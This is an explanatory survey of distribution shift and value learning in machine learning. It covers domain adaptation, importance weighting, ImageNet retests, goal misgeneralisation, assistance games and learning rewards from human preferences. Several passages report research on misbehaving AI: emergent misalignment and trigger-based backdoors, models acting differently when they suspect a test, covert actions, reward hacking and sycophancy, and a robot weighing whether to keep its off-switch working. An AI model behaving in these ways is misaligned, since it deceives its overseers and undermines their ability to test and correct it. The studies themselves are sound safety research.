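| Task | Trained on the old source only | Trained on the new source only | Their adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of thing mentioned: news to conversation | 57.6 | 81.2 | 92.1 |
| Finding the mentions: edited news to the output of a speech recogniser | 78.3 | 83.5 | 88.2 |
| Restoring capital letters: *Wall Street Journal* to ABC broadcasts | 95.5 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
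| Restoring capital letters: *Wall Street Journal* to CNN and NPR broadcasts | 94.6 | 94.7 | 96.8 |

The second row gives F-measure, which penalises both missed and false mentions, and the others give accuracy. Using the old training data lowered the score by 24 points in one case and a tenth of a point in another. That difference would have been much harder to guess than the obvious fact that conversation is further from news than broadcast news is.

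Their method treats the news data and the conversation data each as a mixture of examples that follow patterns peculiar to that source and examples that follow general patterns found in both. For example, "the" is a determiner everywhere, but "monitor" is almost always a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and most likely a noun in a technical manual. The algorithm estimates which examples are general and uses only those from the news data. It works well, but it needs some labelled examples from the new source, so somebody has to know in advance where the model will be used.

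### Estimating the damage in advance

Importance weighting, the simplest method that Amodei and colleagues discuss, estimates how well a model will do on a new distribution p\* using labelled examples only from the training distribution p₀.

Take the spam filter that learned from one office's mail, and suppose that a tenth of that mail was in Portuguese. The filter gets 5% of the English emails wrong and 60% of the Portuguese ones. Its error in the office is

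0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

A hospital in Lisbon then installs it. There, 30% of the mail is in English and 70% in Portuguese, so the error becomes

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 60% = 43.5%

The filter is exactly as good at each language as it was before. Only the mix has changed, and the hospital can find out its mix without labelling anything. Its engineers can therefore calculate the second figure before they install the filter. They give each of the office's labelled emails the weight

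p\*(x) / p₀(x)

which is how much more common that kind of email is in the hospital than in the office. For English the weight is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3, and for Portuguese it is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. Out of 1,000 office emails that the filter didn't train on, 900 are in English, with 45 mistakes, and 100 are in Portuguese, with 60 mistakes. The weighted number of mistakes is 45 × 1/3 + 60 × 7 = 435, or 43.5% of 1,000. The engineers can also use the same weights to retrain the filter, which makes it concentrate on Portuguese.

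The estimate gets noisier as the weights grow. If the filter happened to make 55 mistakes on the 100 Portuguese emails instead of 60, the engineers would predict an error of 40%, and if it made 65 they would predict 47%. If only one office email in 1,000 had been in Portuguese, that email would have a weight of 700. The engineers would then predict an error of about 70% if the filter got it wrong and under 2% if it got it right.

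The method fails if the office never received any Portuguese mail, because p₀ is then zero for those emails and there are none in the test set to weight. All 1,000 test emails are in English, the filter gets 50 of them wrong, and each has a weight of 0.3. The formula therefore gives an error of 1.5%, when the true figure is 43.5%. A careful engineer would notice that the weights average 0.3 when they should average 1. Without that check, the filter would appear to do better in Lisbon than it did in the office.

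Importance weighting also depends on the covariate shift assumption that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, or p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x). An advertisement for surgical gloves is junk in most offices, but a hospital's purchasing department may want it. No weighting of the office's emails could correct for this. Amodei and colleagues' main concern about the assumption is that nobody can test it without labels from the new place, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. Designers can instead assume, for example, that the share of junk changes while junk itself looks the same. This may also be false, but it is easier to check because it affects what the unlabelled emails should look like.

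Counting emails of two kinds is easy, but counting photographs by kind is much harder because almost every photograph is unique and there is no obvious list of kinds. So although the theory was tidy, researchers mostly had to measure how well image classifiers perform on new inputs.

### A new test set made the old way

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made about the smallest deliberate change to the inputs possible. Researchers had competed for almost a decade on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures. Recht's group at Berkeley built new test sets for both by repeating the original procedure. They took the new pictures from the same sources, the Tiny Images collection for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet, and for ImageNet they kept to uploads from a similar period. Two graduate students labelled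 the CIFAR-10 pictures using the original instructions, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked the ImageNet pictures, as before.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 83% to 72%. When it was allowed five guesses per picture, its accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

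There were three possible explanations. Chance was too small, since a test set of 10,000 pictures pins accuracy down to within about a point. Another was that researchers had tuned their models on the old test sets for so long that the scores had become flattering. In that case the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least. On ImageNet a simple formula fitted the models closely:

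new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain on the old test therefore came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues recovered the original scores almost exactly when they included only the easiest pictures from their pool, so the new set was probably just slightly harder.

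This is strong evidence of fragility. The experts in Recht's group tried as hard as they could to keep the distribution the same, yet a change much smaller than moving a robot from a factory to an office still lowered accuracy by 11 points. The result is more encouraging about prediction, because the drop followed a formula, but the group could fit that formula only after collecting and labelling the new pictures.

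### Special methods against plain training

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets in which the change in inputs comes from a real application. In one, a model learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from a different hospital. In another, it learns to recognise animals in pictures from some automatic cameras and is tested on pictures from cameras in other places. In a third, it classifies land use in satellite images from later years than those it trained on, and is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. In the paper's example, a model gets 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

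On all ten datasets, standard training gave much lower accuracy on the new distribution than on the old, and existing methods for dealing with shift didn't close the gap. Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, so these results don't show that real shifts always do this much damage. They left out others they tried, including object recognition for self-driving cars in different places and product reviews from different years, because the shifts made no appreciable difference. The discarded datasets are relevant to the complaint about understanding, because experts in each field had chosen shifts that seemed likely to matter, and it took an experiment to find out which did.

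The methods that failed to close the gap had accumulated over about a decade. Most of them try to make a model rely only on features that work in all of its training sources, in the hope that those features will also work in a new one. For example, a model that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail to recognise one on a beach, but if some training sources show cows elsewhere, an algorithm might learn that grass is not a reliable sign. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such algorithms with plain training, which pools all the examples and minimises the average error. For each of seven image collections, the study held out one source, such as cartoons, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out source. It tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

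Plain training averaged 67.0%, while the special algorithms averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of them. Their plain training also beat the previously published results for the special algorithms, probably because they used a larger network, more altered copies of the training pictures and more careful tuning than earlier researchers.

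Part of the problem is choosing an algorithm's settings. Normally one tries several and keeps those that do best on held-out data, but here the data that matter come from a source that nobody is supposed to have seen. Some earlier papers didn't say how they chose settings, so they may have used the test data. On an artificial dataset of coloured handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that an algorithm called invariant risk minimization got 51.8% when they chose its settings without using the hidden source and 70.2% when they used it. Plain training got 52.0% and 58.5%. So the algorithm can outperform plain training, but only when the hidden source is used to choose its settings. Each method assumes that something stays constant from source to source, and as with covariate shift, the designer can't check this in advance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that no algorithm could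 ever beat plain training.

More varied data helped more than any of this. Amodei and colleagues had suggested training on many distributions at once, which had already worked for speech recognition. The best-known case in vision is CLIP, which Alec Radford, Jong Wook Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On ordinary ImageNet photos, it matched an older standard network's accuracy of about 76%. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP got about 60% and the older network about 25%.

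CLIP may not be any less fragile in Steinhardt's sense. The internet contains a lot of sketches, so they may not have been a new distribution for it. This makes no difference to a user who wants to recognise sketches, but it matters for inputs that are also rare on the internet, such as slides from a hospital with an unusual staining method. Still, general progress has mostly dealt with the problem for image classifiers. The large gains came from bigger models and broader data that people wanted anyway, and special training algorithms contributed much less than researchers had hoped.

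### When accuracy follows a line

The formula that Recht's group found suggested that researchers might after all be able to predict how much accuracy a model would lose in a shift. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, ranging from modern neural networks to decades-old methods such as nearest neighbours. They scored each model on data from the distribution it was trained on and on data from a shifted one, then plotted one score against the other on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%.

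For many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line. The line explained over 99% of the variation between models for new versions of CIFAR-10, and 98% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of data from the original distribution moved it along the line but not off it. Older theory gives only an upper limit on the difference between a model's two accuracies, based on the distance between the two distributions, and in practice that limit often allows almost any result.

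Where such a line exists, a company that has tested a few models on the new distribution can predict the accuracy of the others there. It can also choose between models using the old test alone, since the model that does better on it will also do better on the new distribution. But models on the line are less accurate on the new distribution than on the old one, so a model on the line can still do badly.

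On the tumour slides, a model's accuracy at familiar hospitals was not a useful guide to its accuracy at an unfamiliar one. Models that were right 95% of the time on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the unfamiliar one. The task is to say whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, so a hospital that picked a classifier by its test score could easily have ended up with one that did no better than guessing. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation, and neither did starting from a network already trained to recognise ordinary photographs. Training on strongly altered copies of the slides reduced it a good deal.

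In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the relationship can reverse. If the training data contain enough wrong labels and the inputs contain enough features unrelated to the answer, models that do better on the old distribution can do worse on the new one. For a simple linear classifier, they proved conditions under which the error on the new distribution must be large. When the relationship reverses, a buyer who always takes the model with the best test score would choose the one that does worst on the new distribution.

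So there are now more of the conditions that Steinhardt wanted, but they are hard to use in advance. Miller and colleagues offer a theory, based on normally distributed data, in which the line depends on how the shift changes the correlations between features. It correctly singles out one kind of image noise for which the line fails. An engineer with a new hospital and no labels from it would usually not know enough about those correlations to apply it. (*Agreement-on-the-Line (2022)* gets round the lack of labels by looking at how often pairs of models give the same answer, but this too is for shifts where the accuracies lie on a line.)

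### Skills that carry over and goals that don't

An agent can fail in a more worrying way than misclassifying a picture if it stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

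The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so training rewarded both equally. Like the Portuguese mail, levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour had zero probability in training, so no reweighting of the training levels would have revealed the difference.

Steinhardt's essay treats fragility and wrong values as separate problems, but the coin agent has both. A change in its inputs exposed a wrong goal that had gone unnoticed since training.

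Language models can still behave in surprising ways despite their very broad training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with a security hole, without any warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, they classed about 20% of the model's answers as misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave advice that could injure the user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

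In one of their further experiments, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the resulting model was not broadly misaligned. So the insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect, and what the model learned seems to have depended on whether the code betrayed the user. In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. That model gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present, so anyone who tested it without the marker would have found nothing wrong.

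Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the finding is probably not peculiar to code or to one company's model. They produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports, and in some cases the models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that learns to cheat at its training tasks can also become misaligned in the same broad way.

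In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the mechanism and found a pattern of internal activity, which they named a toxic persona, that was much stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. If this explanation is right, the extra training mostly makes the model behave more like a kind of character it had already learned to imitate from its original training text, which would explain why the misalignment extends beyond code.

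Fragility in this form is a research program. Several groups study it, they have standard ways to produce and measure it, and *Nature* published a version of the work by Betley's group in January 2026. It is also a different problem from the one in 2015. Daumé and Marcu's news classifier was bad at conversations because its training data contained none. Betley's model had been trained on plenty of philosophy and ordinary advice, but a small final set of training examples changed its behaviour on subjects that those examples never mentioned.

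### Tests that don't look like real use

Companies test how a language model behaves before they release it, and they assume it will behave the same way afterwards. That assumption may be wrong if the model can tell tests from real use. Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can do this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from actual use, and asked models to say which were which. The score was the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

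Models' ability to recognise tests affects their behaviour, according to research by Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that a task requires. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that such reasoning made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models suspecting a test, and it's hard to say how much.

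In the terms of the 2016 paper, the test is p₀ and real use is p\*. Designers usually fail to cover some part of p\* by accident, but here the two differ in whatever features make an input recognisable as a test or as real use. Building tests from records of real use helps with ordinary conversations. It doesn't help with the rare and dangerous situations that testers of very capable models care about most, because there are no records of them.

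Rare failures are also hard to predict because tests use far fewer requests than a deployed model receives. Suppose a model does something harmful in one request out of a million. A test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it, but it will happen about 1,000 times in a service that handles a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast such failures. For each test request, they estimate the probability of the harmful response, even if that probability is far too small for the response to show up in an ordinary test. They then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add more requests. The growth is regular enough to extrapolate, and they could forecast the worst cases for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

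This is probably the closest anyone has come to the kind of prediction Steinhardt asked for, and people can use it before a release. But the extrapolation works only if the requests in actual use are of the same kind as those in the test, and Steinhardt's complaint was about inputs that differ from the test. For those, researchers have lines that hold for some shifts and not others, and internal warning signs, such as the toxic persona, for failures they already know how to look for. The complaint that nobody can say in advance when a model will fail has led to a research program but is still largely true.

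## Learning goals from people instead of writing them by hand

When the spam filter throws away a genuine Portuguese email, somebody can see the mistake and correct it by training on more Portuguese mail. A system with the wrong goal may never make a mistake that it can learn from. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt uses this point to defend the idea of mis-optimization, the harm that a powerful AI does by pursuing too narrow a goal. He admits that the idea may seem implausible at first, but he takes it seriously because he thinks it is easier to improve an AI's capabilities than its values.

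### Why a wrong goal can go uncorrected

The robot in the earlier example is rewarded only for moving a box, and a vase stands on its shortest route. Suppose it first estimates that the vase has a 10% chance of falling. It takes that route 20 times, with a new vase each time, and 18 vases fall, so its estimate rises towards 90%. It still places zero value on an unbroken vase, because nothing that happened was evidence about that value. It therefore keeps breaking vases, even though it has become better at predicting when they will break.

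Steinhardt writes that values are "only weakly informed by reality", while reality regularly corrects knowledge. He considers this difference fundamental. In 2015, programmers hard-coded the goals of almost every system, but he thinks the difference would remain even if they stopped.

He seems right about this, with two small qualifications. Experience can correct a goal that only serves another goal. For example, a robot that hurries in order to move many boxes will find out if hurrying makes it drop them. And some false beliefs go uncorrected, such as an office mail filter's beliefs about Portuguese mail if it never receives any.

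Capabilities are not necessarily easier to improve than values, because people can supply the missing feedback about values. If a cleaning robot breaks a vase, the owner will complain, and the company that sells the robot has every reason to collect complaints. Each piece of this feedback takes a lot of effort to collect, but a system might not need many, since a goal may take far less data to learn than a skill.

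But a complaint doesn't correct a goal by itself. The robot could learn only that owners complain about broken vases, and then break vases only when the owner is out. The complaint changes the robot's goal only if the designers have connected the two. During training, they can do this by lowering the reward when someone complains. After training ends, complaints affect the goal only if somebody has built in a way for them to do so.

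Steinhardt compares his argument with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Steinhardt states the thesis as the claim that beliefs and values are independent. He rejects its strongest form without giving his reasons in the essay, but says his own argument often leads to similar conclusions.

Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though, while Steinhardt's is about what a learning process will tend to produce. Orthogonality could be true and harmless if good goals were as easy to install as bad ones. Even if orthogonality were false because every sufficiently intelligent system eventually developed decent values, Steinhardt's worry would still apply if systems became powerful before they developed those values. His claim is also more useful to machine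 learning researchers, because they can do something about a missing training signal.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The only existing framework for learning values that Steinhardt names is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces behaviour. The inverse problem starts with behaviour, for example a recording of an expert driver, and looks for the reward that explains it:

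1. Describe the setting: the possible states (where the car is and which way it points), the possible actions (signals to the wheel and brake), and how each action changes the state.
2. Record what the driver did in each state.
3. List candidate rewards, such as "arrive quickly" and "arrive quickly but keep away from cyclists", and say how plausible each one is beforehand.
4. For each candidate, work out how somebody with that reward would drive. This is itself a reinforcement learning problem.
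5. Give more weight to the candidates that predicted the recording better.

In symbols, for states s and actions a,

P(R | recording) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

If the driver keeps slowing down for cyclists, the second candidate gains weight at the expense of the first.

The fourth step needs an assumption about how people turn wishes into actions. They don't always choose what they like best, so researchers usually assume that they choose it more often than the alternatives:

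P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the better option when β is large. If smoking has a reward of 1 for someone, abstaining has a reward of 0, and β = 1, the probability that they smoke on a given occasion is e / (e + 1), or about 0.73.

An observer who sees a person smoke on 73 out of 100 occasions has to infer why from that number, and more than one explanation fits it.

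| Story | β | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Chance of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes smoking, chooses fairly carelessly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Likes smoking half as much, chooses more carefully | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Dislikes smoking, tends to do the opposite of what they want | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.73 |

The first two stories differ in how much the person would give up for a cigarette. The first and third differ on whether the person wants one at all, so a helpful machine acting on the first would buy cigarettes, while one acting on the third would hide them. Even ten thousand more observations wouldn't help the observer choose between the first and third, because each observation is equally likely under both and so leaves the observer's initial odds unchanged.

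Watching what else the person does can't settle the question by itself. Buying nicotine patches suggests that they want to stop smoking, but somebody with a β of −1 in everything who buys patches must dislike patches too, and the observer can reverse every further action in the same way. In practice, people settle the question by assuming that others mostly act on their wishes and fail in a few familiar ways, such as addiction. That assumption is sensible, but the observer didn't learn it from watching.

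Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this into a general result. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. An agent that chooses one of the compatible rewards and maximises it therefore can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

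Scientists who face many explanations that fit usually prefer the simplest, and the surprising part of the article is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any that fit:

- The person has no preferences and behaves this way regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
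- The person is perfectly irrational and wants to avoid exactly what they do at every moment.

Some unrealistic explanations of a person's behaviour need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation has to be longer because it must include facts about how people go wrong. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner, which turns what they want (the reward) into actions, would have to include that difference. Adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward in any realistic explanation also gives another of about the same length, which says that the person wants the opposite.

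The theorems depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are long is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support mostly with qualitative arguments. They also say that their result is no reason for despair. People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want to find the smallest set that would be enough.

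### Wrong models of people

Steinhardt had asked for guarantees "under well-understood assumptions". He and Owain Evans, who studies how to model people's decisions, later examined what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. They consider inverse reinforcement learning promising overall, but they show how a mistake about a person's actions, information or plans becomes a mistake about their values. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, and if someone keeps forgetting a password, the program may infer that they like resetting it.

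In their worked example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and the program has to estimate how much finishing is worth to her. One version assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After she puts the paper off for six days, this version gives a very high probability that it is worth less to her than the effort. When she finally writes it, the program attributes the whole episode to noise and returns roughly to its starting estimate. Another version allows that Alice may give too much weight to the present, a common explanation of procrastination, and it never gives a high probability that she doesn't care. On day six, a helper using the first version might have cleared her calendar for a holiday instead of helping her finish.

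Another of their examples shows how little accurate predictions can reveal about a person's values. Somebody does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that correctly models the goal can do better by only one percentage point, and a small error elsewhere in its model would cancel that advantage. So a developer who picks the program with the best predictions may well pick one that is completely wrong about the person's values.

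Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that in real life, for example, the way someone studies may reveal that they have an exam in mind. But they point out that simpler language models that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models that included it, contrary to what researchers once expected.

The problem has persisted. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate list the field's three most common assumptions about human choice: that people choose optimally, that they follow the exponential rule above, and that they follow a related rule based on entropy. All three are far simpler than the real relationship between what people prefer and what they do.

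### Games in which only the person knows the goal

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others proposed one response, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now more often called an assistance game. The machine acts in the same environment as the person instead of only observing them. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine does well only if the person gets what they want, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept corrections.

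This supplies the missing connection between a complaint and a goal. Suppose a robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. It puts a 60% chance on the owner being glad, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance on her being sorry, which is worth −10. If it acts at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits and leaves her free to switch it off, she will stop it whenever she would have been sorry, and the expected value is

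0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by keeping the switch working. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives the two conditions for this. The robot has to be uncertain about what the person wants, and it has to treat her decision to switch it off as evidence of what she wants.

Both conditions can weaken. If the owner makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting. If the robot becomes 99% sure that she wants the papers gone, acting is worth 9.8, while waiting is worth 9.7 even if she is wrong only 2% of the time. The surer the robot is of what she wants, the less reason it has to let her interfere, which is dangerous if its model of her is wrong in one of the ways that Steinhardt and Evans describe.

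In 2016 Amodei and colleagues thought the field was still a long way from practical systems with a rich enough model of people for this to work. For years researchers only solved assistance games with about ten possible goals, such as which kind of gemstone to collect. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled a much larger game, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Both players gain a point for each block that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose a point for each wrong one.

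A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search procedure like the one in AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, uses these predictions to plan ahead.

The method also needs a simulated person for the assistant to practise with. Programs trained to build as efficiently as possible were much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly. A model trained to imitate five people in 18 recorded sessions predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues combined imitation with planning, and the resulting simulated player needed about 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with the assistant. With an assistant trained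 to imitate a human expert, it still needed 241.

Real players rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They particularly liked that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed the others. The comparison with imitation favors the new assistant a bit, because the imitation-trained one had only nine sessions recorded by the expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare the new assistant with the full method that companies use for chatbots, which they thought was hard to apply to the game.

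The blueprint is the larger limitation for Steinhardt's question, because a player in this experiment knows exactly which house is right. *AssistanceZero* shows that a machine can find a person's goal among an astronomical number of possibilities when that goal is definite. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people often have no definite goal. If the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some values can't be measured against each other, no single true utility function exists for the machine to estimate. A machine in an assistance game can be unsure which utility function a person has, but it can't represent the possibility that the person has none.

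Several groups continued this work in 2026. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with guaranteed performance in repeated games between a person and an assistant. With these methods, the pair earns in the long run at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false.

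This is close to the kind of theorem Steinhardt wanted, but its assumptions remove much of his problem. After every round, the assistant learns exactly how much reward it earned. The essay argues that the world doesn't provide this information. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what has happened in the game. An assistant that influences what its user wants would violate this restriction. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning has fundamental limits without it.

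Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which the robot can work out the goal in a single step. The person has to choose an action that makes the goal obvious, and the robot has to interpret the action as chosen for that reason. For example, when several moves would advance the task equally well, the person picks the one that makes sense for only one goal. A robot using ordinary inference from behaviour would treat those moves as equivalent and miss the hint. Lazarski and Fisac tested this on a simple block-building task.

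*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language models that can ask their user questions while they work. The assistant has its own model of the user, which deliberately differs from the simulated user that tests it, just as it would differ from a real person. This precaution matters because an agent can learn to exploit a simulated user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the first simulated user was so cooperative that any vague question made it reveal the next part of its request. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user would like to add anything else, so the researchers had to make the simulated user stricter.

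### Rewards fitted to comparisons

The other branch began with a simpler idea: show people two examples of behaviour and ask which is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei tried this with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. The person watches two clips, each *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) says one to two seconds long, and picks one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each moment of behaviour a score that agrees with these choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, gives the rule:

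P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₀))

where r₁ and r₀ are the total scores of the two clips. This is the smoker's choice rule with β = 1 and clips in place of actions. If y is 1 when the person chose clip 1 and 0 when they chose the other, training minimises the sum over all comparisons of

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

If the reward model gives clip 1 a total score of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person preferred clip 1. If they preferred clip 2, it is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent trains on the reward model's scores, and people compare some of its new attempts. To save people's time, Christiano's group trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most.

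In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them the true reward. Instead, non-experts gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. With about an hour of human time, the researchers could also teach new behaviours for which no reward existed, such as backflips by a simulated one-legged robot.

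This is evidence against a simple version of Steinhardt's asymmetry. The agents needed less than 1% of their experience to learn what people wanted, and the rest to learn how to act. But a backflip is easy to recognise, and the judges had no reason to change their minds about it later.

Comparisons also avoid some of the problems with learning from observed behaviour. The rule still makes the normative assumption that people choose what they prefer, and *B-Pref* notes that a judge with systematic biases could cause it to learn the wrong goal. But the assumption is more believable for comparisons, because a smoker who calmly compares two descriptions of their own life, with no cigarette within reach, is much more likely to say what they want than to act on it.

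A reward model trained on human comparisons learns what people prefer when they look at an example, which can differ from what they would want if they knew everything about it. Suppose judges compare two clips, one of a robot sweeping dirt into a bin and the other of it sweeping dirt under a rug. They prefer the bin, and their choices teach the robot a difference that it could not have learned from a measure of visible dirt. If the clips show only the finished room, they look the same, the judges split evenly, and the reward model gives both methods the same score. The robot will then sweep dirt under the rug if that is quicker.

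Feedback corrects a wrong goal when the person giving it can see the consequence that matters, or learns of it later and can still report it. Amodei and colleagues illustrated the second case with a mess hidden under a rug. Hiding the mess would corrupt the easily collected signals that an agent relies on between rare inspections. They also noted that fixing the reward model in advance, to keep the agent from interfering with it, prevents people from correcting it with new feedback.

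Language models made the method standard. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same request. A reward model fitted to these rankings supplied the reward for a final stage of reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for users, changing the model's goal helped more than making the model over a hundred times larger. The researchers said they had aligned the model with the preferences of a particular group of contractors, who followed OpenAI's instructions, and not with human values in general.

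OpenAI later saw what happens when approval replaces that kind of guidance. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The ratings were accurate, since users did like those answers. (A system can also push a learned reward so far that it stops tracking even approval, which is a form of reward hacking.)

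### Values written in prose

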